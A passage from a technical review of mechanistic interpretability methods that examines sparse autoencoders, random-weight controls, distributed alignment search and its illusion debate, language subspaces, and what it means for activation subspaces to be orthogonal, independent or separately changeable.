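This was common. Pairs of annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sets were top examples or random ones:

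| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest values on a coordinate | 25 | 80% |
| Highest values on a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random choice | 29 | 14% |

The random directions were as easy to describe as the coordinates. Across four text collections, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the geometry of the activation space. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the most extreme points in any direction tend to come from one cluster and share a topic. Each text collection also occupies its own region, so the cluster at the extreme differs between collections. The annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns, since they differed widely in how many they found.

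Looking at the whole range of values gives a better idea of a direction's meaning. The researchers sorted the sentences into five groups by their value on a coordinate and counted how often each word occurred in each group. Within a single collection of sentences, the count rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of coordinate-word pairs, but it did so in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs. That is still far more than chance would produce, so some directions do have a consistent meaning, but most of the apparent meanings depended on the collection.

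A prediction test can miss this mistake. The description "questions about songs" would predict coordinate 221 quite well on more questions from Quora. To catch it, the new cases have to come from different kinds of text, which is why Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets.

### Controls with random weights

Even a description that predicts new cases may reflect the input text rather than anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) tested this by training sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. In one kind of copy, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance.

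A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder. Given texts with some tokens marked, it then used each description to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature. Features from the trained and random versions of the largest model scored about the same. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each token got a new random vector every time it appeared. In the smallest models, features from the trained version scored higher.

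A random transformer can produce describable features because it still turns the same token into the same vector, and later layers preserve much of that information. A feature that responds to one word is easy to describe correctly. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew with depth, which suggests more abstract features, while in random models the features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. They stress that autoencoders may still find learned features in trained models, but a high average score is not enough to establish that an autoencoder has done so.

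NDM's blocks for the current token and for position may not depend on training, because this information enters GPT-2 before the first layer and would also be present in an untrained copy. Blocks for the previous token or for repetition are harder to explain without training, because they require attention to particular earlier tokens. Running NDM on an untrained GPT-2 would show which blocks depend on training, but Huang and Hahn didn't include this control.

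Other measures do separate trained from untrained models. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports high detection scores on a random GPT-2, but the features didn't reappear when the autoencoder was trained from another seed. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features in the raw coordinates of three models. Average scores were 0.76 to 0.84 in the trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 in untrained ones, where 0.5 is chance. The search found no coherent features in the untrained models. For image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that only some of the metrics it tested distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones and from random activations.

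*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. In its most successful baseline, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on predicting activations from descriptions, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72.

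They did about equally well on an intervention test, scoring 0.73 and 0.72. This test replaces some of the features active on "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

These directions were not truly random, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves a perpendicular component of length 0.6 that can be trained freely. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the intervention score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the reconstructions became much worse. That score is still high for random directions. The test involves learning which features to replace, and with 73,728 to choose from, some combination may work by chance. An intervention should therefore be compared with a random baseline that has the same freedom to select features.

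The benchmarks can also be faulty. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tracked autoencoders' scores during training. Scores on targeted probe perturbation with 500 features went down, as if training made the autoencoders worse. With 50 features, repeated runs on the same autoencoder gave scores that varied by 23% of their average. Liu and Han used this benchmark to compare ICA with autoencoders, so ICA's lead on it is weak evidence that ICA is better. Sparse probing, where ICA roughly matched the autoencoders, was much less noisy.

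### Rotating features within the same subspace

A random baseline usually changes both the subspace and the directions inside it. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (October 2026) separated the two by rotating features within the subspace they span, which changes the directions but not the subspace. They tested whether this rotation makes the combined effect of several features harder to predict by adding up their individual effects.

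For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features of a sparse autoencoder. Feature *i* contributes the vector δᵢ to the activation, which is its strength times its direction. They kept a random subset *S* of these contributions, removed the others, left the rest of the activation alone, and measured the model's behavior *g*(*S*), such as the gap between the scores of a correct and an incorrect verb. Using 256 subsets, they fitted the additive prediction

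*g*(*S*) ≈ *c* + the sum of θᵢ over all features *i* in *S*.

They then tested it on 128 other subsets. Their measure, the first-order SAE additivity residual, is the share of the variation that this prediction misses:

SAR₁ = (average squared error) / (variance of *g*).

SAR₁ is 0 if the effects add up. Suppose there are two features, and *g* is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. The best additive prediction is −¼ with neither feature, ¼ with one and ¾ with both. Its average squared error is 1/16 and the variance of *g* is 3/16, so SAR₁ = 1/3.

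For the comparison, they mixed the 16 contributions using random orthogonal matrices that leave the sum of the contributions unchanged. With three contributions, one such matrix replaces δ₁ with (−δ₁ + 2δ₂ + 2δ₃)/3 and changes the other two in the same way. The mixtures span the same subspace as the contributions, and removing a random subset of either changes the activation by the same amount on average, so only the choice of coordinates differs.

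They tested six behaviors in each of three models, using 100 prompts and eight rotations per prompt. The autoencoder's own features had the lower median SAR₁ in all 18 cases, typically by a factor of about two. The table shows the two largest gaps, the two smallest and two in between. The last column gives the share of prompts on which the autoencoder's own features did better than the median rotation.

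| Model | Behavior | SAE features | Rotated | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Choice of pronoun | 0.024 | 0.141 | 98% |
| Mistral-7B | Subject-verb agreement | 0.022 | 0.120 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Greater-than | 0.063 | 0.178 | 100% |
| Gemma-3 4B | Copying a name | 0.041 | 0.083 | 98% |
| Gemma-3 4B | Indirect object | 0.021 | 0.024 | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | Greater-than | 0.065 | 0.066 | 54% |

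This is good evidence that the directions inside a subspace matter, not only the subspace. But part of the gap may come from unusual activations. In the three-feature example, keeping only the first mixture leaves −⅓ of δ₁, and autoencoder features normally can't be negative. The network may respond less regularly to such an activation.

Additive effects also don't guarantee a readable meaning, since SAR₁ doesn't involve descriptions. The experiment compares autoencoder features only with random rotations, so other directions, such as those from ICA, might do as well or better. Even with the rotated coordinates, adding up the effects explained between 82% and 98% of the variation.

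The effects of individual features were much less informative in a test of steering, which adds feature directions to a model's activations to change its behavior. Ma and colleagues added different combinations of 16 published steering directions to Llama-3.1 8B, each at its own layer, and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. The sum of the individual effects left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained. Including an extra term for every pair of directions reduced this to 39%.

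## What changes when the subspace is learned for a named variable?

ICA and NDM split an activation space first, and a researcher then works out what the parts mean. With distributed alignment search (DAS), the researcher names a variable first, such as whether two objects in the input are the same, then searches for a subspace that carries it. The search can find a subspace that produces the right outputs but plays no part in the network's normal computation.

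### From a causal model to a rotation

DAS needs a causal model, which is a small program that solves the task through named intermediate variables. Geiger and colleagues used a task with four objects *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*. The answer is "true" if both pairs (*w* with *x*, *y* with *z*) are equal or both are unequal. The obvious program computes two variables, left (*w* = *x*) and right (*y* = *z*), and checks whether they agree. To find out whether a trained network does the same, DAS works like this:

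1. Choose a layer, and a block size for each variable.
2. Draw two inputs, a base and a source. Run the program on the base, but give one variable the value it has on the source. The program's output is the prediction.
3. Run the network on the base and patch the variable's block with its value from the source.
4. Measure how far the network's output is from the prediction, and adjust the rotation *R* by gradient descent to reduce the difference. The network's own weights stay fixed.
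5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with many pairs of inputs.

The score is the interchange accuracy, the share of patched runs in which the network's answer matches the program's prediction.

Suppose the base is (A, A, B, C) and the source is (D, E, F, F). Left is true and right is false in the base, and the values are reversed in the source, so the correct answer is "false" for both. If we give the base the source's value of left, both variables are false, so they agree and the program predicts "true". To match the program, the network has to give an answer that it gives on neither input. Patching the whole activation fails because it reproduces the source's answer, "false". Patching a block with no effect leaves the base's answer, which is right only when the two inputs have the same value of left. If true and false are equally common, patching such a block gives an interchange accuracy of 0.5.

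In the first layer of a network with 16 hidden units, DAS reached an interchange accuracy of 1.00, while the best result from a search over groups of neighboring units was 0.60. Replacing the learned rotation with the nearest assignment of whole units gave 0.73. The search therefore missed a better assignment, and 0.60 understates what single units can do, but 0.73 is still far below the DAS score. These units use ReLU, so this is another case in which a nonlinearity on each unit did not give each variable its own units. The DAS scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the training pairs, so they may be too high.

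The choice of program also matters. A program whose only variable is the identity of the first object solves the task too, but it scored at most 0.52 with DAS in the first layer. By the third layer, even the two equality variables scored only about 0.5, presumably because the network had already combined them.

### A perfect score can hide a different variable

Geiger and colleagues also studied a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". Their program has one variable for whether the first word implies the second, and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. At layer 9, DAS again reached 1.00, while the nearest assignment of raw coordinates scored 0.51. (The paper also gives nine scores for a search over groups of coordinates, but they are identical to the nine for the equality network, which suggests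 a copying error.)

They then trained a second rotation inside the learned block to test whether part of it carried the identity of one word, and it did, with an interchange accuracy of 0.97 to 0.98. The block therefore seems to hold the two words rather than the relation between them, which later layers can compute from the words. In the equality network, the same test scored about 0.5, so the block for left did hold the relation between the objects. The first DAS score was perfect in both cases, so it could not distinguish them.

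Another check applies DAS to networks with random weights. DAS could not raise interchange accuracy above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A large enough space contains directions that happen to push the output the right way, and gradient descent can find them.

### Learning the size of the block

DAS requires the block size in advance. For an activation with 1,024 dimensions, a full search would mean training up to 1,024 rotations. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the boundaries of the blocks together with the rotation. If a variable's block runs from boundary *b*₁ to boundary *b*₂, the rotated coordinate *k* gets the weight

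*m*ₖ = σ((*k* − *b*₁)/β) · σ((*b*₂ − *k*)/β), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

The patched coordinate is then *m*ₖ times its source value plus (1 − *m*ₖ) times its base value. If *b*₁ = 0, *b*₂ = 300 and β = 10, the weight is 0.99 at coordinate 250, 0.73 at 290, 0.5 at 300 and 0.01 at 350. The soft edge lets gradient descent move the boundary. Training gradually lowers β towards zero, which sharpens the edge. For the final test, every weight becomes 0 or 1.

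Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters and a 4,096-dimensional residual stream. The model had to say "yes" if a price lay within a given range and "no" otherwise, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. All four programs in the table solve the task perfectly, so the model's answers alone can't show which program it resembles.

| Variables in the program | Best interchange accuracy | Approximate score with a random rotation |
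|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper limit? | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The range itself | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The two programs that compare the price with a limit fit much better than the other two. Each score is the best over several layers, tokens and training runs, but all four programs had this advantage, so the difference between them is still informative. Successful blocks took up only 5% to 10% of the space, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions.

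The subspaces also worked on new prompts. A rotation trained with the range 5.49 to 8.49 scored 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on the range 2.51 to 5.51. When the researchers added irrelevant text, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", the best score was 0.83 with either change. These tests mattered because an untrained model with the same architecture had scored up to 0.69, slightly above the 0.66 from always guessing the most common answer. In that model, DAS could just as easily find a subspace that favored the words "dog" and "give". The untrained model's score fell to zero on the new prompts.

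In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used Boundless DAS to test whether five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, copy rare and common tokens by different mechanisms. The information that distinguished the frequency groups fitted into 29 to 32 of 512 dimensions in the smallest model and 12 to 14 of 2,048 in the largest. Interchange accuracy was 1.0 in every model. But swapping the whole activation in the smallest model transferred the token to be copied only 47% of the time, so the perfect score probably measures the transfer of frequency information, not of the copied token.

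Boundless DAS needed only 19 or 20 dimensions in Pythia-160m, well below the 32 dimensions of NDM's smallest blocks in GPT-2 Small. The two models have residual streams of the same width, so this comparison is useful for judging NDM.

### Comparisons with neurons, PCA and sparse autoencoders

A patch should change the output as predicted without changing other things. RAVEL, a benchmark that Jing Huang, Wu and colleagues released in 2024, tests whether a patch can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, and leave its other attributes alone. On Llama 2 7B, a version of DAS trained to do both did better than PCA, sparse autoencoders and selections of individual neurons.

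*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025), includes a track for locating causal variables. DAS performed best on that track too, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than "neurons", the benchmark's term for the raw coordinates of the activation.

DAS has an advantage in both benchmarks because they score the kind of patch it trains on. The tie between autoencoder features and raw coordinates is harder to dismiss, since neither method fits its axes to the variable. This tie need not conflict with Huang and Hahn's patching tests, in which clustered autoencoder features did far better than coordinate blocks. Those tests measured how strongly an effect concentrates in one block of a complete partition, and a method can do well at that without providing a good way to intervene on a particular variable.

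### How a direction can look causal

Makelov and colleagues used a two-dimensional example to show how DAS can go wrong. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 or −1 depending on the variable, but no later part of the network uses it (it is "disconnected"). The second coordinate is always 0, but the output would change if it took another value (it is "dormant"). The network therefore doesn't use this plane to pass on the variable.

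If we now patch along the diagonal *v* = (1, 1)/√2, with the base at (1, 0) and the source at (−1, 0), the projections onto *v* are 1/√2 and −1/√2. The patch therefore adds −√2 · *v* = (−1, −1) to the base and gives (0, −1), which no ordinary input produces. The inputs differ only in the disconnected coordinate, but the patch also changes the dormant one, which affects the output. Patching either coordinate alone would not have changed the output.

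This can happen easily in an MLP. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small maps 3,072 neuron activations to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues tested the MLP in layer 8 on completing a sentence with the right name. This MLP lies between heads that write the repeated name's position to the residual stream and heads that read that position, but earlier work had found that the MLP contributes little to the task. They used DAS to find two directions for the position, one in the MLP's neuron activations and one in the residual stream after the layer. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names, and how often the model switched to the wrong name.

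| What they patched | Reduction of the gap | Switched answers |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the main name-copying heads can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

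In the MLP, one direction had a far larger effect than all 3,072 neurons together, and most of that effect depended on a component that the network can't read. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check and had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the later heads' attention was most sensitive. The earlier heads also wrote to it. DAS can therefore find a real variable, but its training score alone does not show that it has found one.

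In their most informative control, Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so finding such a direction is weak evidence of what the MLP has learned. The problem remained when they patched 100 dimensions instead of one. They recommend checking results by other means and using DAS on the residual stream, because every update to a token has to pass through it.

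### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the inventors of DAS, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a direction that carries a variable can have a disconnected part without being suspect. They regard the supposed illusions as facts about how networks represent information.

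Wu and colleagues base their main argument on a small network from Makelov and colleagues' paper. The network turns a number *x* into the hidden values (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals *x*. The third value carries the signal, and patching it from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1 correctly changes the output from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues then remove the disconnected part of this direction, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector raises the output only to 1.8, which is 20% of the intended change. The check would therefore reject the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine.

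This counterexample works only because the remaining vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2), has a length of 0.45, while the patching formula assumes a length of 1. If we rescale the vector, the patch gives the hidden values (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output 2 · 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, which is the full effect. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues did rescale their vectors, but say that rescaling makes the problem worse, which this calculation contradicts. Still, the small network can't be used to show that the check works, because it has a single output. Removing the disconnected part of the misleading direction therefore leaves the same vector after rescaling, and that direction passes the check too. The check is only informative when the layer has many outputs, as in GPT-2.

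Wu and colleagues also argue that an interchange accuracy of 4.2% means DAS failed to find anything, since Boundless DAS reached about 85% in Alpaca. This is a fair criticism of the MLP result as a demonstration of DAS. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a job, so a single component can matter even if intervening on it doesn't switch the answer. Their experiments on factual recall in GPT-2 XL are also harder to dismiss as failed searches, because DAS found MLP directions that did switch answers, for example from "Paris" to "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower. Removing the disconnected part of these directions eliminated the effect.

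The dispute is partly about what counts as the network's real computation. One can also describe the MLP as containing two subspaces that carry the variable and cancel each other out, so that patching one breaks the balance. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible, but find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating heads would contain such a pair. The result with random weights supports them. Under either description, the effect isn't evidence that training gave the MLP a role in the task.

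### Does NDM avoid the problem?

Huang and Hahn give three reasons to trust their patching results: NDM searches for independent blocks rather than large effects, they patched the residual stream, and they inspected what the blocks contain.

The argument from independence is the best of these. In the two-dimensional example, you can tell whether the first coordinate is 1 or −1 from either the projection onto the diagonal or the projection onto its perpendicular, so the two projections share 1 bit. Projections onto the original axes share none. NDM's loss is also lower for the original axes when the first coordinate varies continuously. If an activation is at distance δ from its nearest neighbor, the distances in the two blocks add up to δ with the original axes and to 1.41δ with the diagonal ones. More generally, if blocks are independent, any combination of their usual values can occur on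 ordinary inputs, so patching can't create an activation that never occurs normally. But NDM's blocks still share some information, so this protection is only partial.

Working in the residual stream helps because no earlier component can bypass the patch, but it doesn't guarantee that every direction there plays a part in a given task. Inspection offers the least protection, because the network can ignore a block's contents even when they are readable. Inspection was also little help with the block that dominated the patching test for name position after layer 8, which Huang and Hahn found hard to interpret. Makelov and colleagues' residual-stream direction carries the same information at the same place, so measuring how much of that direction lies inside the block would be a more direct check.

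### Why the map should stay simple

Geiger and colleagues defined their patches for any invertible map, and chose rotations partly because they are easier to compute with. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) dropped the restriction to rotations and proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible nonlinear map can align any network with any algorithm. Their maps reached 100% interchange accuracy in randomly initialized language models, which can't do the name-completion task.

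Suppose every input produces a different activation, and a nonlinear map gives each activation its own code in block 1 and another in block 2. Patching block 1 then combines the source's first code with the base's second code, a pair that no single input produces. The map can send this pair back to any activation, including one that makes the network give the predicted answer. The researcher would then attribute to the network a result that came from the map.

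A rotation can't move each point independently, because it preserves all distances, and fixing *R* also fixes its inverse. A good score with a rotation is therefore much better evidence than the same score with an unrestricted map. It isn't proof, as the results from the large random networks and the MLP with random weights showed. A rotation could also miss a variable that the network stores in a strongly nonlinear way. Both kinds of map therefore need controls, such as untrained networks, new kinds of input and alternative programs that solve the same task.

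### A test on language subspaces

Labels can also define a subspace without training on the model's outputs. Some researchers estimate a language subspace from translations of the same problems and suppress it in the middle layers, hoping to improve the model's reasoning by making it depend less on the language of the question. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar et al., 2026) tested such subspaces in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using math problems in eleven languages.

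They built one subspace from the languages' average activations. To build another, they subtracted from each activation its problem's average over all translations, then applied PCA to what remained. They compared both with ordinary PCA, which uses no language labels, and with random subspaces. For each pair of translations, they measured the share of the squared difference between the activations that lay in each subspace.

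At the layers where the averages-based subspace did worst, ten of its dimensions captured 24.0% to 44.8% of the difference, depending on the model. Ten dimensions of the within-problem version captured 29.6% to 46.2%. Ordinary PCA did better than the averages-based subspace in two of the four models (26.5% against 24.0%, and 34.6% against 32.8%), but the within-problem version beat PCA in all four. With 100 dimensions at one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, it captured 74.0%, while 100 random dimensions captured 2.8%. So the subspaces are far from arbitrary, but much of what they capture also lies in the high-variance directions that PCA finds.

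Punglia and colleagues then removed each subspace and tried to identify the language from the rest of the activation. A linear classifier trained before the removal often failed, with accuracy as low as 24.3% for the averages-based subspace. A classifier trained after the removal was still right more than 99.7% of the time. Removing the ordinary PCA subspace also made the first classifier fail in three of the models, so its failure doesn't show that a subspace is specific to language. So a subspace can capture much of a variable's effect on the activations while the rest of the space still contains enough information to recover the variable.

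The effect on answers was small. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, and its last column counts only answers that are correct and in the language of the question.

| Intervention | Correct answers | Answers in the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Weaken ten dimensions by half | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| Remove one dimension | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

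The intervention with the most correct answers often made the model switch languages. Replacing the worked examples in the prompt with English ones had a similar effect without editing the activations. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.78 points across nine other languages, but the share of answers in the right language fell by 64.71 points. Removing a single dimension gave the only improvement on the combined measure, a gain of 1.60 points, or 44 of 2,750 answers. Some of that gain may be luck, because it was the best of 37 configurations tested on the same problems.

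## Are the parts really orthogonal and independent?

When Punglia and colleagues removed a language subspace from a model's activations, a new classifier could still identify the language from the remaining dimensions, which are orthogonal to that subspace. So orthogonal parts need not be independent, and people who call the parts of an activation "separate" can mean several things.

### Four kinds of separateness

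- Two directions are perpendicular if their dot product is zero, whatever the data.
- Two values are uncorrelated if there is no linear relationship between them.
- Two values are independent if knowing one reveals nothing about the other.
- Two parts are separately changeable if changing one leaves the effects of the other as they were.

Suppose an image model stores "airplane" along one axis and "sky" along a perpendicular one. Of 100 photographs, 10 show an airplane in the sky, 30 show only sky and 60 show neither. Every airplane appears with sky, so the values along the two axes have a correlation of 0.41 even though the axes are perpendicular. If later layers read the two axes separately, one can still remove the airplane and keep the sky.

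The correlation matters when someone estimates the directions from examples. The average activation of the airplane photographs minus that of the others is (1, 0.67), which has a large sky component. *ConceptBasis* (2026) describes this problem in methods that fit each axis to the average of a concept's example images.

Other combinations of the four properties are possible too:

| Example | Perpendicular | Uncorrelated | Independent | Separately changeable |
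|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane and sky | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The two coordinates of a circle of weekdays | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Independent variables along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent variables on perpendicular axes, just before normalization | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Changing only one coordinate of the weekday circle usually gives a point that doesn't represent any day. In the third example, moving the activation along (1, 0) changes the first variable but not the second, provided later layers read the variables accordingly.

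The last example fails because normalization divides the activation by its length. The activation (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). If we set the first coordinate to zero, (0, 4) becomes (0, 1), so the second value the next layer receives is 25% larger. This side effect is small for a block that contributes little to the activation's length, but some NDM blocks have very large values at end-of-text tokens.

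PCA guarantees the first two properties. ICA is designed to find independent components and does not require orthogonal directions in the original space. NDM keeps its subspaces orthogonal and is designed to reduce the dependence between them. Only interventions such as patching test the fourth property.

### Hidden factors in small transformers

*Transformers learn factored representations* gives the best evidence that training can produce perpendicular parts. The researchers generated sequences from five parallel hidden processes. At each step, every process emitted one of three or four symbols, and each of the 432 possible combinations became a single token. The data did not mark the separate symbols within a token.

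To predict well, a model must track what the sequence so far implies about the hidden state of each process. Each process has three possible states, whose probabilities sum to 1, so tracking one process takes two dimensions. Tracking all five separately takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, whereas tracking the probability of every combination of states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. The study predicted that trained models would use about 10 dimensions, with a plane for each process perpendicular to the others, and that they would favor this arrangement even when they had room for all 242.

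At the start of training, it took about 100 dimensions to cover 95% of the activations' variance. After training, it took 11, while the joint representation would have needed 135. The main model's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few to hold the full joint representation, but models with 480 dimensions gave similar results.

To find the subspace for each process, the researchers varied its symbols, held the other four processes fixed, and applied PCA. The five subspaces had 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when pooled, so they shared few directions. These counts don't show that the subspaces are orthogonal, because two directions 53 degrees apart also count as two dimensions whether separate or pooled. A more informative, direct measure of overlap fell markedly for all ten pairs of processes, but only for the first two principal components of each subspace, the number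 the theory predicts.

In a second experiment, each process depended on the ones before it. This made their hidden states correlated, but the model still learned a factored representation. NDM might merge such blocks even though the network represents them separately.

The third experiment replaced some tokens with random ones, so that a factored representation would lose accuracy. If one symbol in a token looks implausible, the whole token is probably noise, so the model should also give less weight to the other four symbols. This makes beliefs about the five processes depend on each other, and five separate planes can't represent that dependence. At every noise level, the models' activations first shrank to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they later expanded, and the models recovered some of the lost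 accuracy.

The study measures dimensions by variance, so it can miss small but useful parts of a representation. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) constructs an example that looks factored only because one direction dominates. After whitening, its score drops to 0.509, where 1 means perfectly factored. A model could similarly store links between processes in the last 5% of its variance. The study also trained without weight decay, and weight decay encouraged related features to share directions in Prieto and colleagues' networks. Finally, the study's data came from five processes of known size, unlike natural text.

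### Familiar and new tasks

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) found a different kind of separation. They trained small transformers on sequences that each followed a hidden task, such as rolls of a die with unknown bias. For a die seen in training, the model's activation was close to a weighted average of learned task vectors, with weights that tracked the probability of each die. For a new die, the model relied on how often each number had come up.

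Yan and colleagues removed one subspace at a time to test whether these two abilities use different subspaces. The table shows how much of the benefit of context the model lost each time. A value above 100% means the model predicted worse than it did without any context.

| Sequences | Task-vector subspace removed: familiar tasks | New tasks | Second subspace removed: familiar tasks | New tasks |
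|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 211.1% | 12.1% | 4.0% | 95.8% |
| Markov chains | 132.0% | 13.1% | 2.1% | 99.6% |
| Linear regression | 83.6% | −1.0% | 3.0% | 85.4% |

Removing random directions instead of the second subspace cost at most 3.0%. The two abilities are therefore largely separately changeable.

The right angle between the subspaces is weaker evidence, because Yan and colleagues searched for the second one only among directions perpendicular to the first. They also measured, without this restriction, how much of the activations for new tasks lay in the task-vector subspace. The share was high early in training and, when the training data contained many tasks, later fell to about that of a random subspace. In a high-dimensional space, unrelated subspaces are nearly perpendicular anyway. Yan and colleagues saw a similar arrangement in pretrained language models, but they didn't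 intervene on those.

### Features that need more than one direction

A split into single directions can't separate the coordinates of the weekday circle into independent parts. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, developed a test for such features. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts *a* and *b* that meet one of two conditions:

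- The parts are independent, as the latitude and longitude of a place might be.
- The feature is a mixture, in which *b* is exactly zero for a distinct share of the inputs. A dog's breed is a mixture if each breed has its own perpendicular direction.

Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so the test measures how close they come to each. For features in a plane, the separability index is the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of activations that fit in a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

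Engels and colleagues applied the test to GPT-2 Small, using the clustering of sparse autoencoder features that Huang and Hahn later adapted for their baseline. They scored planes spanned by each cluster's main directions of variation. The clusters for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century all formed circles, and they ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 clusters.

They then tested whether larger models use such circles for questions like "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. Moving an early-layer activation to another day's place on the circle, and setting the rest of the activation to its average, had almost as large an effect as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can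 calculate with it.

These results are evidence against splitting activations into single directions, but not against splitting them into blocks, since a block can hold a whole circle. Huang and Hahn compare their groups of mutually exclusive features to irreducible features, but the comparison is loose because such a group is a mixture and therefore reducible. In the earlier three-dimensional example, each of the three lines in the *xy*-plane holds a third of the activations. Seven exact points on a circle would also be a mixture, since a line through two of them holds two sevenths of the points. The circles in real models are less discrete. In Mistral, for instance, "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday.

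Engels and colleagues also propose that models store far more of these multi-dimensional features than they have dimensions. If so, these features are in superposition too, and no partition can give each one its own block. The researchers call their evidence preliminary, and they don't know why they found so few interpretable examples.

### Which angles count?

Methods that learn an orthogonal *R* use the ordinary dot product to decide which directions are perpendicular. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) argues that the training objective gives no reason to prefer this dot product. A token's score is λᵀγ, where λ is the final activation and γ is the token's unembedding vector. If we replace every γ with *A*γ and every λ with (*A*⁻¹)ᵀλ, for any invertible matrix *A*, all scores stay the same.

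For example, let λ = (2, 1), and let two unembedding vectors be (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Both tokens score 2. We can choose *A* so that it turns the unembedding vectors into (1, 0) and (0, 1) and λ into (2, 2), and both tokens still score 2. The angle between the unembedding vectors changes from 53 to 90 degrees without affecting any prediction.

Park and colleagues therefore choose a different inner product. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination. A change from English to French and one from English to Russian are not. A causal inner product makes all separable concepts perpendicular. Park and colleagues assume that separable concepts are also independent across words drawn at random from the vocabulary, and arrive at

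⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. This is the ordinary dot product after whitening. Their assumptions leave one free scale per dimension, and they set all of these to 1 without a principle for doing so.

The definition requires separable concepts to be perpendicular, so the formula is best tested on concepts it wasn't built from. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the reported right angles appear almost everywhere, even where they shouldn't. In the formula's favor, *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a sparse autoencoder found no meaningful features in unembedding vectors without whitening.

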